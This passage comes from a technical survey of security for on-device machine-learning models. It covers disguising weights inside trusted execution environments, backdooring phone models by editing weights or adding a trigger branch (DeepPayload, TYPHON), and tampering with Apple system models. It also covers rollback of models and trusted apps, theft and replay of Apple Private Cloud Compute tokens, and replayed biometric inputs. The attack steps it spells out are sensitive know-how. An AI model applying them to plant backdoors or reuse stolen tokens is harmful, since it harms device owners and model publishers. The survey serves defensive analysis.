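| Reported speed | 2.8–4.8 times the latency of an unprotected model on a graphics processor | About 71% of the throughput of a TEE–GPU system without the disguise |
| Use of the TEE | Twice per inference | At every protected layer |
| Attacker's assumed resources | Any number of queries, with inputs of his choice | The public model and up to 10% of the training data |
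| Basis of the security claim | A mathematical argument | Tests against known attacks |

ConvShatter's slowdown looks smaller, at about 1.4 times, but the two figures have different baselines and measures. Mao and colleagues timed single inputs on a laptop with an Intel TEE, while Zheng and colleagues counted images per second. With AlexNet, ConvShatter processed 5,860 images per second, compared with 4,560 for the earlier scheme GroupCover and 7,975 for the baseline. Neither team reports results from a phone.

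Amulet's latency figures also exclude preparation time. The TEE must generate new masks for every inference, which took 0.72 seconds for the smallest GPT-2 model. Mao and colleagues suggest doing this while the device is idle, which could work for an app that classifies an occasional photograph. But if a language model needs new masks for each token, a 100-token answer would need 72 seconds of preparation. Disguising a model also increases the storage it needs, from 223 to 677 MB for the largest ResNet.

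The evidence for ConvShatter's security is weaker. Zheng and colleagues report that attackers' copies were on average 0.56 times as accurate as copies trained only on the model's answers. As with the extended scheme, a result below 1 mainly means that the attacker would have done better to ignore the disguised weights. The paper also appears unfinished, since the 16 percent saving in its abstract still has a note beside it to insert the real value.

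ConvShatter's published algorithm has a more basic weakness, because it saves time by subtracting the same combination from every filter in a layer. If the original filters were (3, 4) and (2, −1) and the TEE subtracted (10, 10) from both, the accelerator would receive (−7, −6) and (−8, −11), which still differ by (1, 5). Zhou and colleagues would call this a rank-1 mask, the type that Collapse removes. ConvShatter's shuffling and decoys would complicate such an attack, but shuffling did not protect ArrowCloak.

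### Proofs and known attacks

Amulet makes the strongest claim of these schemes. Mao and colleagues say they have proved that the accelerator learns no information about the weights, however many queries the attacker makes. They argue that for any disguised matrix and any candidate for the original, some choice of secret masks would turn one into the other. This shows that many originals are possible, but it does not show that each remains exactly as likely as it was before the attacker saw the disguised matrix, which zero information also requires.

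Amulet's formulas for attention layers, the parts of a transformer that relate words to one another, contradict the claim more directly. The TEE releases two of the weight matrices in such a layer as *N*⁻¹*W*ᵥ*S* and *S*⁻¹*W*ₒ*N*, where *N* and *S* are secret. Anyone can multiply the released matrices:

(*N*⁻¹*W*ᵥ*S*)(*S*⁻¹*W*ₒ*N*) = *N*⁻¹*W*ᵥ*W*ₒ*N*

The sum of the diagonal entries of this product is the same as for *W*ᵥ*W*ₒ, whatever *N* is, so an attacker can calculate that sum exactly for the private weights. Mao and colleagues analyse each layer separately and then argue that combining the layers reveals nothing more, so they miss this leak. The sum alone is far from enough to reconstruct the model, but an attacker who knows the public model could compare its version of *W*ᵥ*W*ₒ with the released matrix product and try to solve for *N*. Nobody has reported testing how well that works.

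The proofs in the Collapse paper do not show that any of these schemes is secure. Zhou and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, a combination of operations is no easier to attack than its parts, but the combination may still be insecure when each part leaks. Their other results show only which schemes belong to the same family.

*SLIM*, by Wang, Guan and colleagues, describes the same trade-off across the field. Schemes with security guarantees are slow because they use the TEE so often, and fast schemes are insecure. The paper proposes a framework meant to avoid this trade-off, but it will need the kind of hostile testing that ArrowCloak received.

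No efficient scheme described here for disguising private weights has a sound security proof, so confidence in each one depends on whether it survives the attacks tried so far. TEESlice has a stronger argument because the weights it exposes are already public, but it still has to protect the slices and the data passing between them and the accelerator. For the other schemes, developers should assume the protection may be temporary. ArrowCloak, for example, appeared in 2025 as the answer to ArrowMatch, and two attacks on it followed about a year later.

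## Changing a model on the phone, and integrity checks

Keeping a model secret does not prevent tampering. An attacker can edit its weights, add operations to it, or alter only the code that prepares its inputs. To harm other people, the attacker must either get them to install the altered version, usually as a repackaged app, or gain enough privilege on their phones to change files there.

### Editing the weights

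An attacker who can write to an unencrypted model file can easily change a weight, because common phone formats store weights as ordinary numbers in known places. Choosing which weights to change is harder, because the altered model must misbehave in a particular way and otherwise work normally. *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports that earlier attacks on deployed models relied heavily on gradients to find those weights. Its own method requires only the model's architecture. The attacker overwrites a narrow path through the network with one trained in advance to recognise a trigger.

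TYPHON, a 2026 attack on phone models, needs no training. According to Huang and colleagues, it rebuilds the read-only model as an editable copy, calculates the malicious weights directly and writes them in. The altered model may be less accurate in general or contain a backdoor. The watermarking tool THEMIS works in much the same way, so model owners can use the technique too.

TYPHON requires access to the model file but no control over the phone's other software. The survey gives no success rates for TYPHON, and the same researcher led the work on both the survey and TYPHON. Huang and colleagues note that the attacker would struggle to find the few influential weights in a large model without gradients. This may be less of an obstacle than they suggest, since REOM can restore gradients for most of the on-device models its developers tried.

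### Adding a branch to the computation graph

A model's computation graph specifies which operations it performs and how data flows between them. Li, Hua and colleagues (2021), in *DeepPayload*, left a model's weights unchanged and added a second path from its input to its output. The attack works as follows:

1. The attacker extracts the model from an app and converts it into an editable graph.
2. He adds a small network that examines each input image and gives a score for the presence of a trigger, such as a red warning icon.
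3. He adds operations that turn the score into a switch, *m*, which is 1 if the score is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise.
4. He replaces the model's output with

*y* = *m* *t* + (1 − *m*) *f*(*x*)

Here *f*(*x*) is the original model's answer to the input *x*, and *t* is the answer the attacker wants. When the trigger is present, *m* is 1 and the user gets *t*; otherwise *m* is 0 and the user gets the normal answer. The formula uses multiplication and addition to do the job of an "if" statement, which neural networks don't have.

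The attacker can train the trigger detector in advance, without knowing anything about the target model. Li and colleagues blended five photographs of each trigger into 13,394 public images to train the detector, then tested it on new photographs from 30 people. It recognised the warning icon in 89.3 percent of the photographs that contained it, a face mask in 73.2 percent and a handwritten letter in 58.1 percent. The 93.5 percent success rate given in the abstract for the warning icon is the share of all photographs, with and without the icon, that the detector classified correctly.

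The extra branch is hard to notice in use. On five standard image models, it added less than 2 milliseconds per image and reduced accuracy by 0.9 to 1.4 percentage points. None of the antivirus engines on the scanning service VirusTotal flagged the altered apps. Someone who inspects the graph is more likely to notice the branch, because a path that bypasses the whole original model is unusual. MalModel, a later attack that Huang and colleagues describe, hides its payload among the model's parameters instead.

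Li and colleagues tried to backdoor 116 Android apps and succeeded with 54, or 47 percent. They counted an app as a success if it still ran normally with the altered model. In one face-login app, they set *t* to the model's numerical description of the owner's face, so the app accepted anyone who held up the trigger. This attack requires a photograph of the owner.

Of the 62 failures, 34 were apps that resisted repackaging, for example by checking their own signature and stopping if it had changed. The other 28 used file formats or inputs that the tool did not support but a more complete one might. The 34 apps may still be vulnerable, because an attacker could try to remove the check, or could change the model without repackaging the app by intercepting an unprotected download or using a malicious app to alter files in shared storage.

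### Altering the code that prepares inputs

An app has to convert a camera image into the format its model requires, typically by resizing it, rotating it and rescaling its colour values. If the model requires values between 0 and 1 but the app supplies values between 0 and 255, the model's output may be useless even though the model is intact.

In *Beyond the Model* (2023), Sang, Huang and colleagues attacked this step in apps that use ML Kit, Google's library of ready-made AI features. They unpacked each app, changed values such as the image's size, rotation or format, and repackaged it. Developers had often given the relevant functions meaningless names, so the researchers searched instead for the numbers that identify image formats, which stayed the same.

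The researchers inserted their code into 261 of 320 apps, or 82 percent. They tested a random selection of the altered apps, and most no longer worked properly whatever the input. Users would soon notice an app that always fails, so these results demonstrate sabotage more than a hidden backdoor. However, an attacker could write code that alters only certain images.

Huang and colleagues class this as an input-level attack, but it requires changing the app's code, which takes the same access as repackaging. The attacker does not need to open the model. A hash or signature check on the model file will not detect the change, so the developer also needs to protect the code around the model.

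### Editing Apple's system models

Agyemang and colleagues edited models that belong to the operating system, which an attacker cannot reach by repackaging an app. They first counted 1,137 models and separate weight files across an iPhone X, a virtual iPhone running iOS 26.1, and six firmware images for iPhones, iPads, Apple TVs and Macs. They counted copies on different platforms separately, so there are fewer distinct models. Identical copies also help an attacker, because an edit prepared for one platform should work on another.

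The researchers found readable parameters in 368 artifacts, or 32 percent. Part of this count depends on a scanner that sampled each weight file and checked whether its bytes formed plausible 32-bit numbers. It classed 281 weight files as readable, but in 43 of these the sampled values were all the same, and a stricter test left 238. The scanner may have missed readable parameters outside its samples, so the researchers treat 368 as a lower bound. Readable weights make it easy to work out which bytes of a model to change, though they do not by themselves let anyone change it.

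In the main test, the researchers took a small model that helps arrange suggestions on the phone and overwrote four of its weights, 16 bytes in all, with extreme values. On seven of eight test inputs, the model switched from grouping events together to showing the most recent one, with a probability of 1. On the eighth, the two options tied. In a second model, which predicts whether the user will engage with a widget, a 64-byte edit reversed every test answer.

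The first model's weight file is only 208 bytes long, so the 16-byte edit changed about 8 percent of it. The result does not show that changing 16 bytes would give an attacker similar control over a language model with billions of weights.

The attack also required a jailbroken phone, because root alone does not unlock the sealed system volume. On the virtual iPhone, one operation made the volume writable until the next restart. Agyemang and colleagues found no check on a model's weights when software loaded them, so the sealed volume was the only control they observed. Restarting the phone restored the seal and the original predictions. They argue that someone who controls the boot chain could make the edits permanent, but they did not demonstrate this.

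The effect on users is also uncertain. The researchers loaded the same files that Apple's system services use and saw the predictions change, but they did not observe any service acting on an altered prediction.

The researchers did not report the weight edits to Apple, because an attacker would need root access to the phone. They did file three reports on other findings. One covered an Apple hand-gesture model that crashes any app that loads it, and the other two covered internal build identifiers and a storage path left in model files. Apple reproduced the crash but declined all three because it did not consider the findings breaches of a security boundary. The researchers agree with Apple about the crash.

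They recommend checking a hash each time the phone loads a model, which they say would have caught every edit with little overhead. This would help against an attacker who can write to model files but cannot change system code. It would help less against the attacker in their experiment, who controls the boot chain and may be able to remove the check.

A fixed hash also does not suit a model that the phone is supposed to change. Apple marked three families of models as updatable, so the phone can retrain them on the user's behaviour. Apple's signature cannot cover weights that do not exist until the phone calculates them. The phone would have to sign each new version itself, with a key that an attacker cannot use.

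### When each check acts

Each safeguard examines the model at a particular moment, so an attacker can try to make the change afterwards.

| Safeguard | When it acts | What it covers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check | At installation or after a download | An app package or a model's files | Later changes to the stored files |
| Verified boot | When the phone starts | The boot chain and operating system, including built-in models | Models that apps download for themselves |
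| Hash tree | Each time the phone reads a block from storage | A whole partition (dm-verity) or one file (fs-verity) | Changes to data already in memory |
| Memory check | While the model is in use | Weights or code in memory | Changes made and reversed between checks |

### Signatures on apps and models

Android requires a signature on every app. When a user installs an update, the phone checks that it comes from the same signer as the installed version. An attacker who repackages an app has to sign it with his own key, so the phone rejects the altered app as an update. But someone who does not have the original installed can still install the altered version as a new app, for example from a third-party store.

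An app's signature does not cover a model the app downloads later, so the model needs its own signature. With the OpenSSF format described earlier, the app checks the signature on the publisher's list of file hashes, then checks each file against that list. It should also fail the check if a listed file is missing, and reject any unlisted file it would otherwise load.

The app must know in advance whose signature to accept. The OpenSSF format lets a publisher sign with an ordinary key, a company certificate or Sigstore, a public service that links a signature to an online account and records it in a public log. Anyone can use these methods to produce a valid signature, so an app that accepts any valid signature would accept a backdoored model that an attacker had signed. A developer can prevent this by building the expected key or account into the app, where the app's own signature protects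 it.

The right publisher's signature covers only the finished files. It does not show whether the model is current, which data the publisher used, whether anyone altered the training code, or whether the model contains a backdoor. Evidence about training has to come from separate records of that process.

### Verified boot and hash trees

Verified boot extends the signature check along the boot chain to the operating system each time the phone starts. The phone can hash small parts of the system in full, but hashing several gigabytes at every start would take too long. Android therefore verifies a single hash for each large partition at the start and checks the data as it reads it.

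This works because the single hash is the top of a hash tree. For a 4 GiB model, the publisher divides the file into 4 KiB blocks and calculates a 32-byte hash for each:

4 GiB / 4 KiB = 1,048,576 blocks

1,048,576 × 32 bytes = 32 MiB of hashes

The publisher then divides the hashes into 4 KiB blocks, each holding 128, and hashes those blocks too. Repeating this until only one block remains gives three levels:

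| Level | Number of hashes | Total size | 4 KiB blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 1,048,576 | 32 MiB | 8,192 |
| Middle | 8,192 | 256 KiB | 64 |
| Top | 64 | 2 KiB | 1 |

The hash of the top block is the root hash. The publisher needs to sign only this 32-byte hash. The whole tree takes up about 32.3 MiB, or 0.8 percent of the model's size.

To check one block of the model, the phone hashes it and compares the result with the stored hash at the bottom level. It then checks the block containing that hash against the middle level, the middle block against the top level, and the top block against the signed root. This takes four hash calculations on a total of 16 KiB, instead of one on the whole 4 GiB. The phone can remember which parts of the tree it has already checked. If an attacker changes a single byte of the model, he must also change a hash at every level, and the top block then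 no longer matches the signed root.

The Linux kernel, which Android uses, offers two versions of this method. The first, dm-verity, protects a whole read-only partition, so it suits models built into the operating system. The second, fs-verity, protects individual files and makes their contents read-only. Since Android 15, apps have been able to turn on fs-verity for their own files, including downloaded models.

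Both methods check data again whenever the phone rereads it from storage, so they can catch changes to memory-mapped parameters, such as Gemma's, that a single check at start-up would miss. But fs-verity does not stop someone from replacing the protected file with another, so the app must compare the file's fs-verity hash with a signed value each time it opens the model. An attacker who controls the kernel can bypass both methods, because the kernel does the checking.

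### Bit flips and checks during use

A bit flip in memory changes a model after these checks have finished. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses the same rows of memory cells so rapidly that electrical interference flips bits in neighbouring rows. The attacker doesn't need permission to write to the model's memory, but must run a program on the same device and get the model into vulnerable cells. The file in storage doesn't change, so its signature and hash tree remain valid, and reloading the model from that file removes the flipped bits.

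Flipping one bit can have a large effect because some bits matter much more than others. If a model stores the weight 0.75 as a 32-bit floating-point number, flipping the highest bit of its exponent turns it into about 2.6 × 10³⁸. Quantisation limits how much a flip can change a weight. An 8-bit integer weight of 5 becomes −123 if its highest bit flips, and no flip can take it outside the range from −128 to 127.

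Quantisation gives less protection if a compiler has turned the model into machine code. *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits* (2023) tested 16 compiled programs and reduced their accuracy to that of random guessing with an average of 1.4 bit flips. The attack changed the code that runs the model's operations, so a check on the weights alone would miss it. The tests used DDR4 memory, which is common in PCs. Phones generally use low-power memory, so the result does not show how easily an attacker could cause the same flips on a phone.

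A program can look for such changes by hashing the weights and code in memory at intervals. Frequent checks slow a language model down. It typically uses most of its weights for every token, so hashing all of them after each token would roughly double the amount of data the phone reads from memory. Checking less often saves time, but the model can give wrong answers between checks. The checking program also needs protection, for example in a TEE, because an attacker with root could otherwise turn it off. Some memory can correct a single flipped bit automatically but may fail to correct several flips close together.

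When a TEE sends matrix multiplications to an accelerator outside it, it can check the answers instead of the accelerator's memory. Suppose the accelerator should multiply an input *X* by weights *W* and returns *Y*. The TEE chooses a secret random column of numbers, *r*, and tests whether

*Yr* = *X*(*Wr*)

If *Y* is wrong, the two sides will almost certainly differ. This test, known as Freivalds' algorithm, takes about 1.8 million multiplications for 768 × 768 matrices, compared with 453 million for recalculating *XW*. The TEE can reduce the work further by calculating *Wr* when it loads the model. But accelerators often round their results, so the TEE has to allow small differences. An attacker may be able to hide a small change within that margin.

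## Replaying old models, tokens and inputs

Signature and hash-tree checks accept any genuine file, including one that the publisher has since replaced. Attackers can also replay access tokens and recordings of faces or voices that were valid when someone first used them.

### Remembering the version number

Suppose version 3 of a model misreads some stop signs and version 4 fixes the flaw. The developer signed both. If an attacker puts version 3 back on the phone, its signature verifies and every block matches its hash tree. The phone can reject it only by remembering which versions are too old:

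accept the file if its signature is valid and *v* ≥ *v*ₘᵢₙ

Here *v* is the file's version number and *v*ₘᵢₙ is the lowest version the phone still accepts. The signature must cover *v*, or the attacker could relabel version 3 as version 5. After installing version 4, the phone raises *v*ₘᵢₙ to 4 and rejects version 3 from then on.

The phone must store *v*ₘᵢₙ as a monotonic counter, a number that can only increase. Storing it in an ordinary file would give little protection, because an attacker who copied the phone's storage before the update could restore the old model and the old number together.

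Android's verified boot uses this method for the operating system. Each signed system image contains a rollback index, and the phone refuses to start an image whose index is lower than the one in its protected storage. The phone raises the stored index only after the new system has started successfully, because a faulty update could otherwise leave the phone with no system it is allowed to start.

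The rollback index covers models built into the operating system but not those that apps download. An app developer can build the minimum model version into the signed app, along with the publisher's key. To replay a model below that minimum, an attacker must then install an older version of the app, which Android normally blocks. Rahman's *Android update fixes vulnerability that let system apps be downgraded beyond factory* describes a flaw, since fixed, that let system apps be downgraded below their factory version. An attacker with root can also change the app's code as it runs.

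### Replay-protected storage

Many phones keep such counters in a Replay Protected Memory Block (RPMB), a small area of the flash storage chip. The TEE and the chip share a secret key, and each uses it to calculate an authentication code for its messages. Two further values stop an attacker from replaying those messages:

- For a write, the TEE includes the chip's current write count, say 41. The chip accepts the message only if its own count is also 41, then raises the count to 42. A recording of the message fails from then on.
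- For a read, the TEE sends a nonce, and the chip includes it in the reply. A recording of an earlier reply contains the wrong nonce.

App developers generally cannot use RPMB directly because they do not have the key. For this reason, the SD Association expects mainly device manufacturers to use the memory card version described in its *Replay Protected Memory Block (RPMB)*.

RPMB has had replay flaws of its own. *Replay Protected Memory Block (RPMB) protocol does not adequately defend against replay* (Hatleback, 2020) reports that an attacker who holds the device can replay old write commands and failure messages. The TEE may then act as if a successful write had failed, or as if the block contained something it does not. The paper lists Google, Intel and MediaTek as affected. The practical damage depends on how each device uses the block, and the only effect a vendor had confirmed was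 denial of service.

The secret key is another weak point. Fukami, Buurke and Geradts (2024) studied how manufacturers program the key into storage chips and were able to extract it. Anyone who has the key can write a lower version number with a valid authentication code.

### What an offline phone cannot know

A counter records only the newest version that has reached the phone, so a phone that has only ever received version 3 will accept version 3 even if the developer released version 4 a month ago. An attacker who controls the network can exploit this by blocking the update and replaying an old signed announcement that version 3 is current.

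The Update Framework (TUF), an open design for software updates, limits this attack with expiry dates. The publisher signs lists of current files and their hashes, and a short timestamp file that identifies the latest lists. The timestamp soon expires, so the publisher renews it often, perhaps daily. A phone rejects an expired timestamp and any list older than one it has already accepted. With a seven-day expiry, an attacker can hide an update for at most seven days.

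The phone also needs a clock that the attacker cannot set back. Even with one, an offline phone cannot distinguish a week without updates from a week in which someone blocked them. When the timestamp expires, the phone must either stop using the model or run one that may be out of date. Continuing makes sense for photo search, but a bank might want its face check to stop.

*Rollbaccine* (2025) makes a related distinction for cloud storage: a system is rollback-detecting if it never runs on old data, and rollback-resistant if it also recovers enough data to continue. If a system only detects rollbacks, an attacker can still use one to deny service. That is usually tolerable for a published model, because the phone can download the current version again. It is worse for a model that the phone has retrained on its owner's behaviour, because there may be no other copy.

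A server can store a record of the phone's current state. *Trust Management as a Service* (2020) describes a cloud service that stores the latest root hash of each application's files. In strict mode, an application can restart only if it reported its final hash when it last closed. A phone could use a similar service, but it would need a connection, and the server would have to protect its own records against rollback.

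### Old trusted programs on Android phones

Rollback can also defeat the TEE that protects a model. On many Android phones, trusted applications are signed files in Android's ordinary storage, and the TEE loads them when Android requests them. An attacker who controls Android can supply an old version of a trusted application with a known flaw, then exploit the flaw to enter the secure world. *Downgrade Attack on TrustZone* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports this risk on devices from Google, Samsung and Huawei.

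*Spill the TeA* (Busch, Mao and Payer, 2024) examined whether phone manufacturers raised a trusted application's rollback counter after fixing a vulnerability in it. The researchers collected 1,330 firmware images for 51 phone models and matched the 35,541 copies of trusted applications in them with 37 publicly known vulnerabilities. The phones came from Samsung, Xiaomi, Oppo, Vivo and Transsion, which together had more than 65 percent of the Android market.

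Manufacturers had rarely used the counters to block vulnerable programs. The researchers found 190 counter increases, of which only 22 blocked a program with a known flaw. On the latest firmware, vulnerable programs could still load on 29 of the 51 phone models. There were 265 such cases, counting a program once for each model it affected. When a manufacturer did block a vulnerable program, it did so an average of 99 days after the flaw became public. Only Samsung used the counters. The program format of BeanPod, a TEE on some Xiaomi and Transsion phones, had no field for a counter.

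The researchers then tried the attack on fully updated phones, which they rooted to imitate an attacker in control of Android. On a Samsung S9, a Samsung S10 and a Xiaomi Redmi 9A, they loaded 21 old programs with known flaws and made 15 of them crash. The S10 rejected another program because Samsung had raised its counter. On the S10 and the Redmi, they also took control of a trusted application. The program they exploited on the Redmi came from another model's firmware and had never been part of the Redmi's own, so removing a flawed program from an update does not stop an attacker from loading it.

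Raising a counter can also reveal a flaw. Samsung raised the counter of a video-protection program on its A10 after fixing a critical vulnerability, but not on the S10, S20 or A40, which used the same code. Anyone who compared the firmware could infer that the old program was worth attacking on the other three. Busch and colleagues therefore recommend raising the counter on every affected model before announcing the flaw.

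Samsung told the researchers that phones released after the Galaxy S22 have rollback prevention, but that it could not add the feature to the older phones they had reported. Xiaomi, Oppo, Vivo and MediaTek had not replied by publication. The study excluded Google's phones. From the Pixel 6 onwards, Google includes trusted applications in the signed firmware and does not let Android load others, which prevents this attack but also keeps out other companies' programs.

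The figure of 29 models comes mainly from reading the counters, because the researchers had only four phones for loading tests. A manufacturer can also block old programs by changing the signing key, but the researchers saw new signatures on only eight programs. Many of these phones are now old, but *Not To Be Trusted*, a later Chaos Computer Club conference talk, still calls missing rollback protection a widespread problem on Android. A developer who wants to put a model in a phone's TEE should therefore ask whether the phone rejects old trusted applications, including those unrelated to the model.

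### Replaying encrypted memory

An attacker with suitable hardware can replay the contents of memory while a program runs. In October, The Hacker News (2025) reported on Battering RAM, an attack on Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP, which protect programs and virtual machines on servers. The attack uses a $50 interposer, a circuit board that researchers built to sit between the processor and a memory module.

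The board behaves normally while the server starts, so the server passes its security checks. The board then changes the address signals so that two addresses lead to the same memory cells. The attacker can then save a piece of encrypted data and, after the program changes that data, put the old version back. The processor decrypts the old data without an error. Keysight (2025) reports that the attack let the researchers read and write protected SGX memory and falsify attestation on the AMD system.

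Encryption alone doesn't stop an attacker from replaying old memory contents, because the old data was correctly encrypted for the same location. The processor could detect the replay by keeping a hash tree over its memory and storing the root on-chip. Unlike the tree for a model file, this one has to change with every write, which uses memory bandwidth and slows programs down. The server designs that Battering RAM attacked left out this protection.

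The researchers demonstrated these attacks on servers, not on phones. KU Leuven (2025), the university of some of the researchers, says an attacker needs physical access to the server's motherboard, for example as a maintenance worker. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope. Phones usually have memory soldered close to the processor or stacked on top of it, so inserting a board would be much harder. But TrustZone does not require encrypted memory, so an attacker who reached a phone's memory connections might not need a replay. The findings will matter more if phones adopt encrypted memory for protected models. The server attacks also affect developers who rely on such servers to release decryption keys to phones.

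### Apple's two tokens

A phone often needs a token to use a model that is too large to run locally. Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, sends requests for such models to servers called Private Cloud Compute (PCC). In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) found that a Mac proofreads text with its local model but uses PCC to summarise an email.

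Apple has to check that each request comes from an Apple device, but it does not want to know which one. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, a relay run by another company hides the device's internet address, and each request carries a single-use credential based on blind signatures. With a blind signature, a server signs a message without seeing it. In the RSA version, the device multiplies its message *m* by a disguise made from a random number *r*, and removes the disguise after the server has signed:

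(*m r*ᵉ)ᵈ / *r* = *m*ᵈ

The exponent *e* is public, *d* is the server's secret, and each calculation keeps only the remainder after division by a public number *n*. Suppose *n* = 33, *e* = 3 and *d* = 7. A device with the message 5 and the random number 2 calculates 5 × 2³ = 40 and sends the remainder, 7. The server calculates 7⁷ and returns the remainder, 28, which the device divides by 2 to get the signature 14. Anyone can check the signature, because 14³ = 2,744 leaves a remainder of 5, the original message. The server handles only 7 and 28, so it can't later match 5 or 14 to the request. Real systems use far larger numbers and format the message first.

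PCC uses two kinds of token:

1. The device proves to Apple's identity service that it is genuine and receives a Token Granting Token (TGT).
2. It sends the TGT through the relay to a second service, which returns a batch of One-Time Tokens (OTTs). This service limits how many OTTs each TGT can obtain.
3. For each request, the device encrypts the prompt and the TGT for the PCC servers and attaches an OTT. A gateway checks the OTT, and a PCC server then decrypts the request and can check the TGT.

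The first service can identify the device but does not receive the requests, while the others receive the tokens but not the device's identity. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Too Private to Tell* that a TGT lasted several days and an OTT about 12 hours. Both are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy.

### Serpent and the reused one-time tokens

In April 2026, Zhou and colleagues published Serpent, an attack that moves these tokens from one Mac to another. The victim must run a malicious app, which does not need root, and click "Allow" when macOS asks whether the app may read a stored credential. On macOS 26.0, the app could read the tokens in the user's login keychain, the system's password store, and send them to the attacker. The attacker then replaced the tokens in his own Mac's keychain with the stolen ones.

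The researchers used up one Mac's allowance until Apple's services rejected its requests and stopped issuing it tokens. When they imported a second Mac's tokens, the first Mac worked again immediately. Its requests counted against the second Mac's allowance, and the second Mac eventually reported that Apple Intelligence was unavailable. A thief with a stolen TGT can use up the victim's allowance each day until the token expires, and the victim cannot cancel it. The researchers do not report that the attack exposes the victim's prompts.

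They assume that many users would click "Allow", based on advice in online forums, but they did not test this. They demonstrated the theft only on Macs. An iPhone app runs in a stricter sandbox and cannot ask for another app's credentials this way, so a thief would need a different method.

Apple confirmed the attack and paid a bounty. Help Net Security's *Apple Intelligence flaw kept stolen tokens reusable on another device* lists the flaw as CVE-2025-43509. In macOS 26.2, Apple moved the tokens to a part of the keychain that only software with Apple's special permission can read. This blocks the simple version of Serpent, but an attacker who can bypass the permission check or inspect the memory of Apple's software could still get the tokens, and the fix does not stop stolen tokens from working on another device. Zhou and colleagues say Apple is working on further patches.

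In work presented in June 2026, Dittmar and colleagues tested how Apple's servers handle replayed tokens. They used their own devices, mainly a Mac with its system protections turned off so they could edit the stored tokens. Their tests measure the servers' checks, not how easily an attacker could steal a user's tokens.

The researchers restored a used one-time token (OTT) from a backup and sent it again. The servers accepted the same token between two and five times before rejecting it, even after the researchers restarted the Mac to rule out an open session as the cause. To enforce single use, the gateway must keep a record of every used token until it expires. Several gateways may share these records with a delay, which could explain the reuse, but the researchers did not establish the cause. Since Apple limits the number of tokens it issues, each reuse gives the user an extra request.

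The second test concerned the link between the tokens. Each OTT contains a number calculated from its TGT and a random value called a salt:

OTT number = SHA-256(TGT ‖ salt)

SHA-256 is a hash function, and ‖ joins the two values. A server that has the TGT and the salt can repeat the calculation to confirm that the tokens belong together. Apple's documentation described such a check, but requests still worked when the researchers replaced the TGT, the OTTs, or both with tokens from another Mac.

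Enforcing the link would stop a thief from using a stolen OTT with his own TGT. It would not stop Serpent, which steals both. It also weakens privacy, because anyone who holds the TGT, the salts and the OTTs can tell which requests came from the same device. Apple reduces this risk by giving all three only to the PCC server that processes the request.

The studies differ slightly on how PCC checks the TGT. Zhou and colleagues read Apple's published code and concluded that a server continues even if the TGT is invalid. Dittmar and colleagues tested the live service, which rejected a completely blank TGT but accepted one with a blank signature. Either way, the servers did not enforce the signature check. An attacker still needs a valid OTT, so the service is not open to everyone.

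Apple acknowledged the reports from Dittmar and colleagues and clarified its documentation, but did not change the protocol or the checks. That may be reasonable for a free service with daily limits, where a few extra requests cost little. A company that charged for each request would have more reason to fix the protocol and checks.

### Binding a token without identifying the user

A server can defend against token theft by requiring each device to sign every request with a secret key kept in protected hardware. A copied token would then be useless on another device. But if a device always uses the same key, the server can link all of that device's requests, which Apple designed PCC to prevent.

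Zhou and colleagues argue for cryptographic binding but do not give a protocol for it. They announce three complete defences but describe only mitigations. One is to replace the TGT signing keys every few hours instead of every few days, so that stolen tokens expire sooner. Others are to encrypt stored tokens with a key in Apple's secure hardware, or to keep tokens only in memory and request new ones whenever the software starts. These would make theft harder or less useful without weakening anonymity much, but would also mean more requests to the identity service.

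Established cryptographic techniques could in principle provide both properties. One approach is to give every token its own key:

1. The secure hardware creates a new key pair and puts the public key inside the token's message.
2. It disguises the message and signs the disguised version with the device's permanent key. The identity service already knows the device at this stage, so this reveals nothing new.
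3. The service blindly signs the message.
4. When the device spends the token, the hardware signs the request with the token's own key.

The server receives a different key each time, so it can't link the requests. A thief who copies the token still lacks the private key. The hardware must be able to disguise the message itself, because if this were left to software, a malicious program could insert a key held elsewhere.

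Another approach, direct anonymous attestation, lets a device prove that it holds a valid hardware key without revealing which one. To limit use, the hardware can attach a tag to each request:

*t* = *F*ₖ(day, *i*), with *i* between 1 and 1,000

The outputs of the function *F* look random to anyone without the device's secret key *k*. The device proves that it calculated the tag correctly without revealing *k* or *i*. A device that tries to make a 1,001st request in a day has to repeat a tag, which the server can detect. Otherwise, tags from different requests appear unrelated.

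These proofs take more computation than an ordinary signature and would make it harder for a manufacturer to block a device whose key someone had extracted. Neither approach stops malware that stays on the victim's device and uses the hardware to sign the attacker's requests. That attack would require continued control of the device, whereas Serpent requires only one copy of the tokens.

### Recorded faces and voices

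A phone can run the current model with a valid token and still process an old input, such as a recording played to a bank's face check. In a presentation attack, an attacker holds a photograph or screen up to the camera. In an injection attack, an attacker feeds a recording into the phone's software as if it were live camera video. Injection requires more control over the phone or app, but it avoids the glare and screen patterns that a detector might check for. An attacker can likewise present a recorded voice by playing it near the microphone, or inject it by inserting the audio directly.

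Challenge-response checks apply the idea of a nonce to a person. The bank asks for something unpredictable, such as three head movements chosen from left, right, up and down. This gives 4³ = 64 possible sequences, so one recording has a 1 in 64 chance of matching. But an attacker with a clip of each movement can join them in any order. Random digits for a voice check have the same weakness, because ten recorded digits are enough to build any number. A short deadline and a check for smooth transitions make joining clips harder.

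Generated video and audio are a bigger problem. Software that animates a face or imitates a voice in real time can respond to a new challenge without a matching recording, so a fresh response may not come from the right person. Some systems flash random colours on the phone's screen and check the reflections on the user's face. An attacker must then also simulate the lighting quickly and accurately, which is possible in principle.

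Sensor authentication addresses injection. The bank sends a nonce, the phone's TEE takes images straight from the camera, and the TEE signs the images together with the nonce. An app in the normal world can't substitute a recording without invalidating the signature. The phone maker has to give the TEE a protected connection to the camera, which raises the same driver problems as a protected accelerator. The TEE must also do any cropping or compression before it signs, because changing an image's bytes afterward would invalidate the signature.

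Phones already protect the path from some fingerprint and face sensors in a similar way. A phone can use these sensors to confirm that the user is enrolled on it, but a bank can't use them to confirm that the user matches a passport. The bank would also need signed images from the camera and a trustworthy result from the model that compares them. FlexServe's signed receipt could provide that result, since it includes a hash of the model's input that the bank can compare with the signed images.

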